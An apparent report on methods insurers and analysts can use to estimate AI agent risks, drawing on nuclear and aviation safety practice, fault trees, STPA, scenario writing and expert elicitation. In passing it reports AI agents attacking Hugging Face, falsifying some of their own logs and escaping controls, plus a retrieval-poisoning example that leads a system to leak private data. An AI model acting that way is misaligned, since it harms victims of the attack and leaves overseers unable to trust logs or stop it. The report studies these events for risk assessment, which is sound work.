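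The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now analyses such events through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. An analyst takes a probabilistic model of the plant, marks as failed whatever actually failed, and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The Commission calls an event a precursor if its conditional probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. If k precursors with conditional probabilities p₁ to p_k occur in T years of reactor operation, a rough estimate of the accident rate is

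(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / T

Suppose there were twenty near misses over 1,000 reactor-years, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming an accident. The estimated rate is then one accident per 100,000 reactor-years. This estimate is possible even though no accident occurred in the period, and it is better supported by twenty near misses than it would be by zero accidents.

Gordon Woo, a catastrophe specialist at the risk-modelling firm RMS, has promoted a looser method for insurers. *Reimagining History*, a 2017 report he co-wrote with the Lloyd's insurance market, proposed systematically searching past events for ways they could have turned out worse, which psychologists call downward counterfactuals. In 1994, hijackers seized an Air France jet in Algiers, and French officials came to believe that they meant to crash it in Paris. Commandos stormed the plane in Marseille. An insurer that had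 asked what would have happened without the raid could have considered the use of airliners as weapons seven years before the attacks of September 2001.

An analyst could begin a similar search on the July attack like this.

| What happened | How it could have been worse | What the analyst would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agents accessed five datasets connected with the tests | They altered files that thousands of firms download | Whether their access allowed it, and whether any task would have led them to do it |
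| They attacked a software platform | They attacked a hospital or a payment system | Which outside systems they could reach |
| Many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the attack wound down | The runs continued for weeks | Why the runs ended, which METR does not know |
| About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents | The agents falsified enough for the attack to go unnoticed | Whether monitors can work without trustworthy logs |

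The possibility that files were altered matters most to insurers, because it would turn an intrusion at one company into losses at many. Nobody has shown that a safeguard ended the runs, so the fact that they ended is only limited reassurance. California alleges that in a later case, on 20 September, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours.

The analyst should also ask what would have made the attack less serious. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, a similar attack by a customer's agents is less likely than the July events suggest. METR did not check the claims in that report.

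The nuclear formula needs a conditional probability for every event, and these probabilities are hard to estimate for AI. Suppose OpenAI did lose control of agents 80 times. If each case had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.8. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 0.008. Nuclear engineers can narrow such a range with plant models and decades of failure records for valves and pumps. Nobody has comparable records for the safeguards around AI agents, so for now the calculation is mainly useful for helping researchers ask better questions.

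Investigators of AI incidents have the advantage of being able to rerun the same agents with one circumstance changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to pursue, including whether an agent would have gone further under other conditions. To investigate the July attack, METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access, and it expects that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

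### Who has to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning. Two years later NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others and removes their names before publishing them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

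AI laws rely on compulsion, and most of their duties begin only after serious harm.

| System | What people or companies report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation scheme | Any unsafe situation, including near misses (voluntary) | 10 days, to avoid a penalty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure |
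| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models, some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Trout and colleagues note that much of what companies report under the EU law will be visible only to regulators.

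It is unclear whether California's reporting law would cover an event like the July attack, which injured nobody. The law does cover a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if nobody designed the test to provoke the deception and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July agents falsified some of their records, but lawyers could dispute whether this met either condition. California's suit against OpenAI relies instead on public nuisance and unfair competition law.

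Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the aviation scheme, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. They doubt that developers would voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations. METR faced the same difficulty, and acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

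Even full reporting of near misses would not give insurers a rate. NASA warns users of the aviation database that the number of reports on a problem shows only the minimum number of times it occurred, because nobody knows how many pilots did not report it. AI developers would at least learn of one another's mistakes, unlike TWA, which did not learn of United's. California plans to publish yearly summaries of its incident reports from 2027, but the law requires the summaries to be anonymous and aggregated, so insurers may be unable to tell whether two incidents had the same cause.

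## Listing what could go wrong

Incident reports cover only failures that have already happened. Engineers who build aircraft and reactors have to identify possible failures before an accident happens, and they have several methods for doing so. Analysts have begun to use the same methods for AI.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, looks up bank details and sends payments in batches throughout the day. Three safeguards might stop it if something goes wrong. The payment system refuses any batch above a transaction limit. An anomaly monitor, a program that compares new payments with past ones, can suspend the agent within minutes. A human reviewer checks the day's payments every afternoon and can halt them.

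### Starting from one part

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part and writes down how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, how it would affect the rest of the system, and what could prevent it. For example, the payment system's file of suppliers' bank details could contain an old account number because nobody updated it, and the agent would then pay a stranger.

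*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI and adds the signals that would let an operator notice each failure. The analysis also covers failures outside the model, such as a connected tool changing its format without warning or staff trusting the system's output too readily.

Some analysts also rank the failures by severity and likelihood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which training rewards a model for tricking the people who rate its answers, and the model later causes serious damage. The severity is rated "catastrophic" and the occurrence "low but non-zero", which together produce an extreme score. But that occurrence rating could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, so the score comes almost entirely from the severity.

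Many manufacturers score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three numbers. A rare disaster with scores of 9, 2 and 8 gets 144, and so does a frequent nuisance with scores of 4, 6 and 6, so a team that relies on the product alone will treat them as equally urgent. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), language models suggest new failures but score them inconsistently, so people still have to check the results.

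### Backwards from a harm, forwards from a trigger

An analyst who draws a fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the harm is that the company sends wrong payments for more than a day. For that to happen, the agent must start sending wrong payments and all three safeguards must fail, so the analyst joins these four conditions with an AND. The wrong payments could come from an outdated supplier file, a misread invoice or a thief's instructions hidden in an invoice. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR.

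The analyst can then look for serious weaknesses, without estimating any probabilities, by finding the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the harm. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. In this tree, each combination contains four failures. But suppose the monitor and the reviewer both check account numbers against the same supplier file that the agent uses. If the file is wrong, the payments will pass both checks. The harm then requires only two failures, a wrong file and a limit set too high.

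An event tree runs in the other direction, from a trigger to its possible outcomes. The analyst considers each safeguard in the order it would act and draws one branch for success and another for failure. Here the trigger is that the agent begins sending thousands of payments to the wrong accounts.

The tree has four endings, depending on which safeguard, if any, catches the error. The transaction limit acts first. It will stop the batch if it applies to the total, but may not if it applies to each payment. If the payments go through, the monitor may detect that thousands of account numbers have changed at once. If it doesn't, the reviewer may spot the problem in the afternoon, or may check a few familiar names and approve the rest.

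| Transaction limit | Anomaly monitor | Human reviewer | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the first batch | Not needed | Not needed | Time |
| Fails | Suspends the agent | Not needed | A few batches |
| Fails | Fails | Halts payments that afternoon | Up to a day's payments |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Whatever the agent sends before suppliers complain |

An insurer can use this table before anyone estimates the probabilities. The loss in the third ending is larger for a customer whose reviewer works once a week than for one whose reviewer works daily, and a customer without a reviewer has no third ending.

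### When no part has failed

Some accidents happen even though every part works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a shared software tool, which may have been working as its programmers intended. An analyst who listed ways the tool could break might never have thought of agents using it to coordinate an attack.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for such cases. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

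1. The analyst decides which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. The analyst maps who or what controls each process, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For every control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe: nobody takes it when it is needed, someone takes it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough.
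4. The analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the payment example, one control action is suspending the agent. The reviewer might not suspend it when payments are wrong, or might suspend it when they are right, suspend it too late, or restart it too soon. The reviewer can act too late even if nothing breaks. If the monitor sends its alerts every half hour and the agent makes 1,000 payments a minute, 30,000 payments can go out before anyone sees an alert.

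In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI developer whose agents work on its own software. They based their description of the developer on public documents. One concern was that a 30-minute monitoring delay might be too long, given how fast agents act. They also found someone named in the documents who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. They acknowledged that companies may have such a person without saying so publicly.

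STPA takes a lot of work. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months on it part-time. Google judged that finding the defects they uncovered earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If that judgement is right, the time was well spent, but it is easier to see how to prevent an incident after it has happened. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, rather than doubts about the method's value, as the main obstacle to wider use.

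Language models could reduce the work by drafting the lists of unsafe actions and their causes, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes. However, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* points out that a tool that lists hazards can itself fail dangerously, and applies STPA to such a tool. Carlucci and colleagues expect different people working from the same documents to produce different lists of hazards. The method makes the analysts' choices visible, so others can challenge them.

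### From trees to probabilities

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The study broke a reactor accident into smaller events, such as the failure of a valve, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, lets an analyst estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened, if there is enough evidence about the events that would lead to it.

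The study's record is mixed. It drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes when many engineers were worrying about breaks in the largest pipes, and the accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved both a small leak and operators' mistakes. But the study dealt only briefly with fire. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle had started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled many of its safety systems.

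An AI system is harder to divide into parts than a reactor. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note that neural networks don't separate into components with known failure rates, and that a capable system may fail in ways nobody listed in advance. They accept that assessors can't list every possible harm, and offer a systematic way to sample the possibilities.

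An assessor starts with four broad categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor takes one item from these categories, such as the payment agent's access to bank accounts, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. The system could cause harm by doing something badly, such as misreading a file, or by doing something well, such as carrying out a thief's instructions efficiently. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of items, because access to bank accounts is more dangerous in a system that also has the knowledge to hide a fraud.

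The assessor then traces each path from the system to the harm, forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. For example, an attacker adds a document containing instructions to the collection that an AI system consults. The system retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends private data to someone who should not have it.

Finally, the assessor assigns the harm one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band, then records the evidence and assumptions. Bands avoid the false precision of exact figures, but choosing one still takes judgement. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and select the highest reasonable estimate. This caution may suit a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, but an insurer who treated the results as expected losses would charge too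 much.

Wisakanto and colleagues provide a spreadsheet for all this, though when they published, it was an early version in its first user tests. Later work has gone furthest on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the cost if it succeeds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more general method that also uses event and fault trees.

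Cyberattacks suit this approach because security specialists already share a standard list of attackers' tactics, MITRE ATT&CK. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the approach does not work for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably stop or reverse what an AI system does. There is no standard list of steps leading to it, no past catastrophe to learn from, and no mature test of how likely models are to behave that way. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on the state of the art even for the general method.

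### Dark Speculation

A tree helps an analyst who already has a system or a trigger in mind. Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned with catastrophes that nobody has thought of, and they want people to imagine as many of these as possible before they happen. To counter the Lucretius problem, the mistake of treating the worst event on record as the worst possible, they propose paying people to write scenarios continually. They call this "dark speculation".

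A scenario in their sense is more specific than a headline such as "AI disrupts the payment system". Suppose a faulty update to a shared model causes payment agents at 5,000 firms to misread their supplier files on the last working day of the month. A full scenario would need these elements:

- **Happenings:** the update, the misreading, the wrong payments and the failed attempts to recover the money.
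- **Actors:** people, machines or nature.
- **Actions:** what each actor does to bring about the next happening. People and machines may act separately or together.
- **Context:** details such as the date, the firms involved and the amounts.

The main chain of events must not loop back on itself or skip a relevant step. A scenario is more useful if it also contains a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the loss. In this case, the developer could have tested the update on payment tasks before releasing it.

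Carpenter and colleagues give the writing to an "Agency", which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of the government. A separate "Community" of underwriters makes the estimates. They work in a cycle of six steps:

1. The Agency writes a scenario.
2. The Community estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, the Community follows real events and updates its estimates for those.
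4. The Agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. The Agency publishes the scenario and the revised estimates.
6. The Agency writes a new scenario, and the cycle continues from step 2.

The proposal extends a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack.

### What the model proves

For each type of risk, Carpenter and colleagues describe the outcome after time t as

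X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

The first term is a steady trend and the second is random variation around it. The terms in brackets are sudden losses, or jumps, and N(t) is the number of jumps so far. The scenarios concern only the jumps. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out of the estimate any harm that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of skills among doctors who rely on AI.

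Their estimate of the expected loss from jumps adds observed and imagined events:

λ_O × ξ_O + λ_I × ξ_I

Here λ is the number of events a year, ξ is the average loss from each, and the subscripts O and I stand for observed and imagined. An analyst who relies mainly on history and notices only a share π of the imagined risk would produce an estimate that is lower by (1 − π) × λ_I × ξ_I.

Suppose observed events happen once every five years and cost $10 million each, or $2 million a year on average. Underwriters judge that an imagined catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $2 billion, which adds $10 million a year and brings the full estimate to $12 million. An analyst who identifies only 30% of the imagined risk would estimate $5 million a year.

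Carpenter and colleagues call this difference a bias, but they measure it against their own estimate rather than the truth. If the imagined catastrophe has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year, it adds only $0.1 million, and the true total is $2.1 million. In that case, the analyst's $5 million was closer than the underwriters' $12 million.

Carpenter and colleagues also prove that the history-based analyst underestimates how much losses vary, and that speculation is most valuable in its early rounds, before other people have imagined the same risks. One assumption behind these results is that the history-based analyst can't estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters. When Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses, they assume that the mistakes average out to zero. But underwriters who read the same alarming or reassuring articles may all be wrong in the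 same direction, and they will have no claims to check their estimates against.

There is little evidence on whether the process would work in practice. The terrorism exercise shows that insurers can answer such questions, but no matching attack has occurred to check their answers against. Carpenter and colleagues offer proofs but no experiment, and say the best test would be to try the process.

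The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) includes an encouraging story from Markus Gesmann of Insurance Capital Markets Research, a firm that studies specialist insurance. In the early days of commercial flying, he says, someone thought of insuring against mid-air collisions before any had occurred. A simple model put the chance of one at about 14% a year. Between 1955 and 2015, there were 11 that killed more than 100 people, or about 18% a year. The two figures are not as close as they look, because the second leaves out collisions with fewer deaths. People in the industry are also more likely to retell a forecast that turned out to be right.

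Criminals could also learn from published scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose ones they haven't imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for different organisations to combine their lists.

### How complete is a list?

The main objection to all these methods is that a list of possible failures is never complete, and the missing item may be the one that matters. Nobody can measure how many failures a list omits, but it is possible to estimate how many more its writers would think of if they kept going.

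The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War. Suppose a group of people independently write 200 scenarios, and 40 of these describe an event that appears nowhere else in the pile. If you pull out one scenario at random, there is a 40 in 200 chance that it has no match among the rest. The next scenario from the same kind of writer should have about the same chance of being new. In general,

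share still unseen ≈ (scenarios that occur once) / (all scenarios) = 40/200 = 20%

About a fifth of what such writers would produce is still missing from the list, and ten more scenarios should add about two new events. An agency could use these estimates to decide when to stop paying for scenarios or when to look for different writers.

The estimate reflects what the writers can imagine, not everything that could go wrong. If they had all read the same few books about AI, they would repeat one another more often. Perhaps only four of the 200 scenarios would then be unique, and the estimate would fall to 2% even though the list was worse. Using one language model to write all 200 could have the same effect. The result also depends on which scenarios count as the same. If "a cyberattack on a bank" is one event, the list will soon look complete, but if each bank counts separately, it may never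 look complete. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the unseen fifth of scenarios could account for 1% of the expected losses or 90%.

A better test of a list is to compare it with what happens later. An insurer could take scenarios written before 2026 and check how many of that year's agent incidents they describe. This test can't cover catastrophes that haven't happened, but it would at least show whether the scenarios resembled real incidents.

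An incomplete list can still be useful, because many safeguards work regardless of what caused the failure. The company's transaction limit will stop a large wrong batch whether the agent misread a file, obeyed a thief or failed in some way that nobody listed. An insurer can also cap its payout under a policy, whatever causes the loss.

People using a list of possible failures can forget what it leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. In some versions they removed several major branches. People should then have added the probability of those causes to the branch for "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics did little better. An underwriter who receives a long, tidy list of AI failures could easily make the same mistake.

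### The pull of a good story

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. For a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked university students to estimate the probability of a disaster happening that year. One group considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was higher, about 3% compared with 2%.

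This is a serious problem for a method that relies on rich stories. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the people who write the scenarios should not estimate their probabilities. An underwriter with no stake in the story can be sceptical of it, and may decide that a terrifying scenario has almost no chance of happening. In their model, separating the roles helps if underwriters lower an exaggerated frequency by enough to outweigh what the imagined disaster's size adds to the total. That is another assumption, and the students in the flood experiment hadn't written the scenarios they judged either.

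Insurers need a detailed scenario to estimate losses, but the probability should refer to a broader class of events. The chance that exactly 5,000 firms lose money on one specified day is close to zero, and an insurer who used that figure would charge almost nothing. Underwriters could first estimate the probability of any shared fault in payment agents, and then use the detailed scenario to estimate what a typical fault would cost.

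### Which lists can an insurer use?

The same failure can appear in a list under the harm it does, its cause, or the point where it occurs.

| Sorted by | Example | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Carpenter and colleagues' classes, such as infrastructure disruption and biological attack | Deciding what a policy covers and how much it pays | Gives little help with prevention |
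| Cause | The AI version of FMEA, with causes such as bad data and changed tools | Finding faults that many customers share | One cause can produce very different losses |
| Point of failure | The payment agent's event tree | Inspecting a customer's safeguards | Needs redrawing for each type of system |

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the last kind of list easier to compile. It describes a few typical arrangements of AI agents and the failures most likely to affect each, so an analyst can start from the arrangement closest to the system being assessed.

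Mixing the three kinds causes double counting. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalogue, has many overlapping entries. In a catalogue like that, one wrong batch of payments could appear as a financial loss, a model error and a lack of human oversight. An insurer who gave each entry its own expected loss and added them up would count the same loss three times.

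An insurer's list is best organized by harm, with no overlap between entries, because policies pay for losses and a claim must fall clearly inside or outside the cover. The insurer then needs the causes to see which customers could suffer the same loss on the same day. In the payment example, it would ask all customers which model their agents use. It can use the points of failure to write questions for the application form, such as whether the transaction limit applies to each payment or to the whole batch.

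Gesmann says that scenarios help insurers limit their exposure and set prices when data is scarce. A list is enough for limiting exposure, since an insurer can cap its cover for a harm without knowing how often it happens. Setting a price also requires the harm's frequency, which none of these lists includes.

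## Asking experts for probabilities

When a foreseen harm has no recorded losses, someone has to judge how often it will happen. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get such probabilities from people and combine them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, defends the practice by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned against the shuttle's fatal 1986 launch even though they had no large trials to rely on. The paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers must work with rough expert estimates.

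### Splitting a scenario into steps

Few people have an intuition for how likely a company's payment agent is to send wrong payments for more than a day. It is easier to estimate how often the agent would start making errors and how often each safeguard would miss them. An analyst can put each question to someone who knows that step, then multiply the answers along a fault or event tree. If two experts disagree about the total, the analyst can see which step accounts for the difference.

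Splitting a scenario into parts can also reduce error. If an estimate is the product of four probabilities, and each is typically wrong by a factor of three, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine when the errors are unrelated, because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. If all four are too low by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 81.

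Multiplying the probabilities works only if each expert assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose the payment agent starts making errors once in ten years, the transaction limit fails to stop them 1 time in 10, and the anomaly monitor and the human reviewer each miss them 1 time in 20. Multiplying gives one long run of wrong payments in 40,000 years. But if the monitor and the reviewer miss exactly the same errors, because both check payments against the same outdated supplier file, the rate is one in 2,000 years, even though each expert answered correctly about a single safeguard.

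Leaving out a route to the harm also makes the total probability too low. Splitting a route into too many steps can do the same, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If an expert gives each of five steps a 90% probability, multiplying them gives 59% for all five, but the expert might have said 90% if asked about the five as a single step.

### Combining the answers

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity stops a senior or talkative member from dominating. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the narrower range contained the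 true number.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, wanted experts to earn their influence. In his method, they also answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and they do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low values, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the high values. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, over N questions:

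D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. With ten questions, an expert scores about 0.83 if the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four ranges. An expert for whom they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 was too confident, and scores about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts below a chosen calibration score get no weight.

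Abigail Colson and Cooke later reviewed 33 studies that used the method. About 70% of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so most were clearly miscalibrated. In most of the studies, weighting experts by performance beat a simple average on questions held back from the scoring.

Suitable seed questions are hard to find for AI catastrophes. An analyst could ask experts about last year's cyberattacks or the results of model tests, but those who answer well may be no better at judging whether an AI system could escape human control. Ten questions are also too few to test whether an expert can tell a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a million.

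### AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French research organisation, has used expert elicitation to study cyberattacks that criminals carry out with help from AI. In a 2025 pilot study, it gave experts information from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises taken from competitions, and asked them for probabilities based on which exercises a model could solve. Its December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of attack.

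Each of the nine models breaks an attack into steps such as getting into a network, gaining more access and doing the damage. Human experts on a Delphi panel and language models playing the part of experts both supplied estimates, based on scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. A computer then repeatedly drew a random value from the range for each factor and combined the values, producing a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

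SaferAI found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though by different mechanisms in different risk models. Because such a model multiplies its factors together, small changes in each can greatly change the total. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50% and the success rate from 5% to 8%, the total would be $144 million. The uncertainty multiplies too. If those three increases could be anything from zero up to 50%, 150% and 200% respectively, the losses could be anywhere from unchanged to about eleven times as large.

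The least reliable step is probably predicting crime from test scores. A hacking exercise has a known solution and no defender watching, and a criminal group may lack things a model can't provide, such as a safe way to collect a ransom. Once models solve every exercise, their scores can't rise any further even if the models keep improving. Using language models as experts makes it easy to get many answers, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

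### When the reasoning is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters so much for very small numbers. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In their example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Readers put the chance that its argument is flawed at one in a thousand, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. The full probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

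The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for serious and noticeable errors. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on them. An argument can also fail because of an error in its theory, in the model built from that theory or in the arithmetic.

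Physicists faced this problem when people asked whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A physicist said at a conference that the probability was below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, so it is more useful to ask how likely the argument is to be wrong.

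Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any flaw would mean the true risk is higher than estimated, because there is almost no room below one in a billion. A second, independent argument would help. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the extra risk in their example would fall to about one in a billion.

The formula does not give the true risk, because P(X | not A) is also a guess. If P(X | not A) were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be two in a billion. The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error makes almost no difference to an estimate of 5%. The correction matters a great deal when a developer multiplies several safeguards'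 failure rates and concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion.

### Fifty years of nuclear estimates

Nuclear engineers made such estimates early enough for later events to test them. In the 1950s, Congress wanted to know the probability of a reactor accident that might kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and put it at around one in a million per reactor-year. The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

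The 1975 Reactor Safety Study used fault and event trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with 90% confidence that this was right to within a factor of five. The Three Mile Island accident happened less than four years later.

Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, counted 517 reactor-years of American experience with that type of reactor up to February 1981. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.6%, or 12% at the pessimistic end of its range. The accident was therefore evidence against the estimate, but not enough to refute it.

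Dubin and Rothwell (1987) report in *Preparing for the Improbable* that by 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had raised its own estimate to 0.03% a year, or about 1 in 3,300. Studies of individual plants ranged from 0.1% down to 0.0002%, a 500-fold spread. Some of the spread reflects real differences between plants, but the analysts also had to choose what to include. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry, complains that plant studies assume that operators always follow the safety rules, designs have no faults and ageing does no damage. These assumptions all make the result too low.

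The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Core melts have destroyed five large reactors, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, at the pessimistic end of the 1975 study's range. If the true rate were the study's 1 in 20,000, the chance of five or more melts would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting those as one event gives a total of three events, and the chance of three or more is 8%. The strength of the evidence against the study therefore depends partly on whether melts with a common cause are counted separately. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that the study did not cover.

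The study's estimates of severity look worse. *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (Hofert and Wüthrich, 2013) set out to test them against recorded accidents. It quotes the study's annual probability of 1 in 100 million for financial damage above $8 billion. The Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion, far above that threshold even after adjusting for inflation.

### Did insurers know better?

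People who want insurers to help regulate AI sometimes cite nuclear power as a success. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) writes that insurers estimated the frequency of core damage at roughly 1 in 400 reactor-years, while the government's study estimated 1 in 20,000, and that accident data later proved the insurers more accurate. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. The 1 in 400 figure comes from Chernick and colleagues, but their finding is weaker than Trout's account of it.

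They did not report an insurer's forecast. They worked backwards from premiums, using

p = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

Here p is the yearly probability of an accident that costs the insurer its maximum payout, R is the premium, N is the share of the premium that covers expenses, F is the share of losses that comes from such accidents, and S is the payout. A adjusts for things like investment income and refunds. For one property insurance pool, premiums were $1 million to $1.75 million, expenses were 30%, F was 75%, and the payout was $300 million. With A set to 1, p is between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327. After looking at the other pools, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

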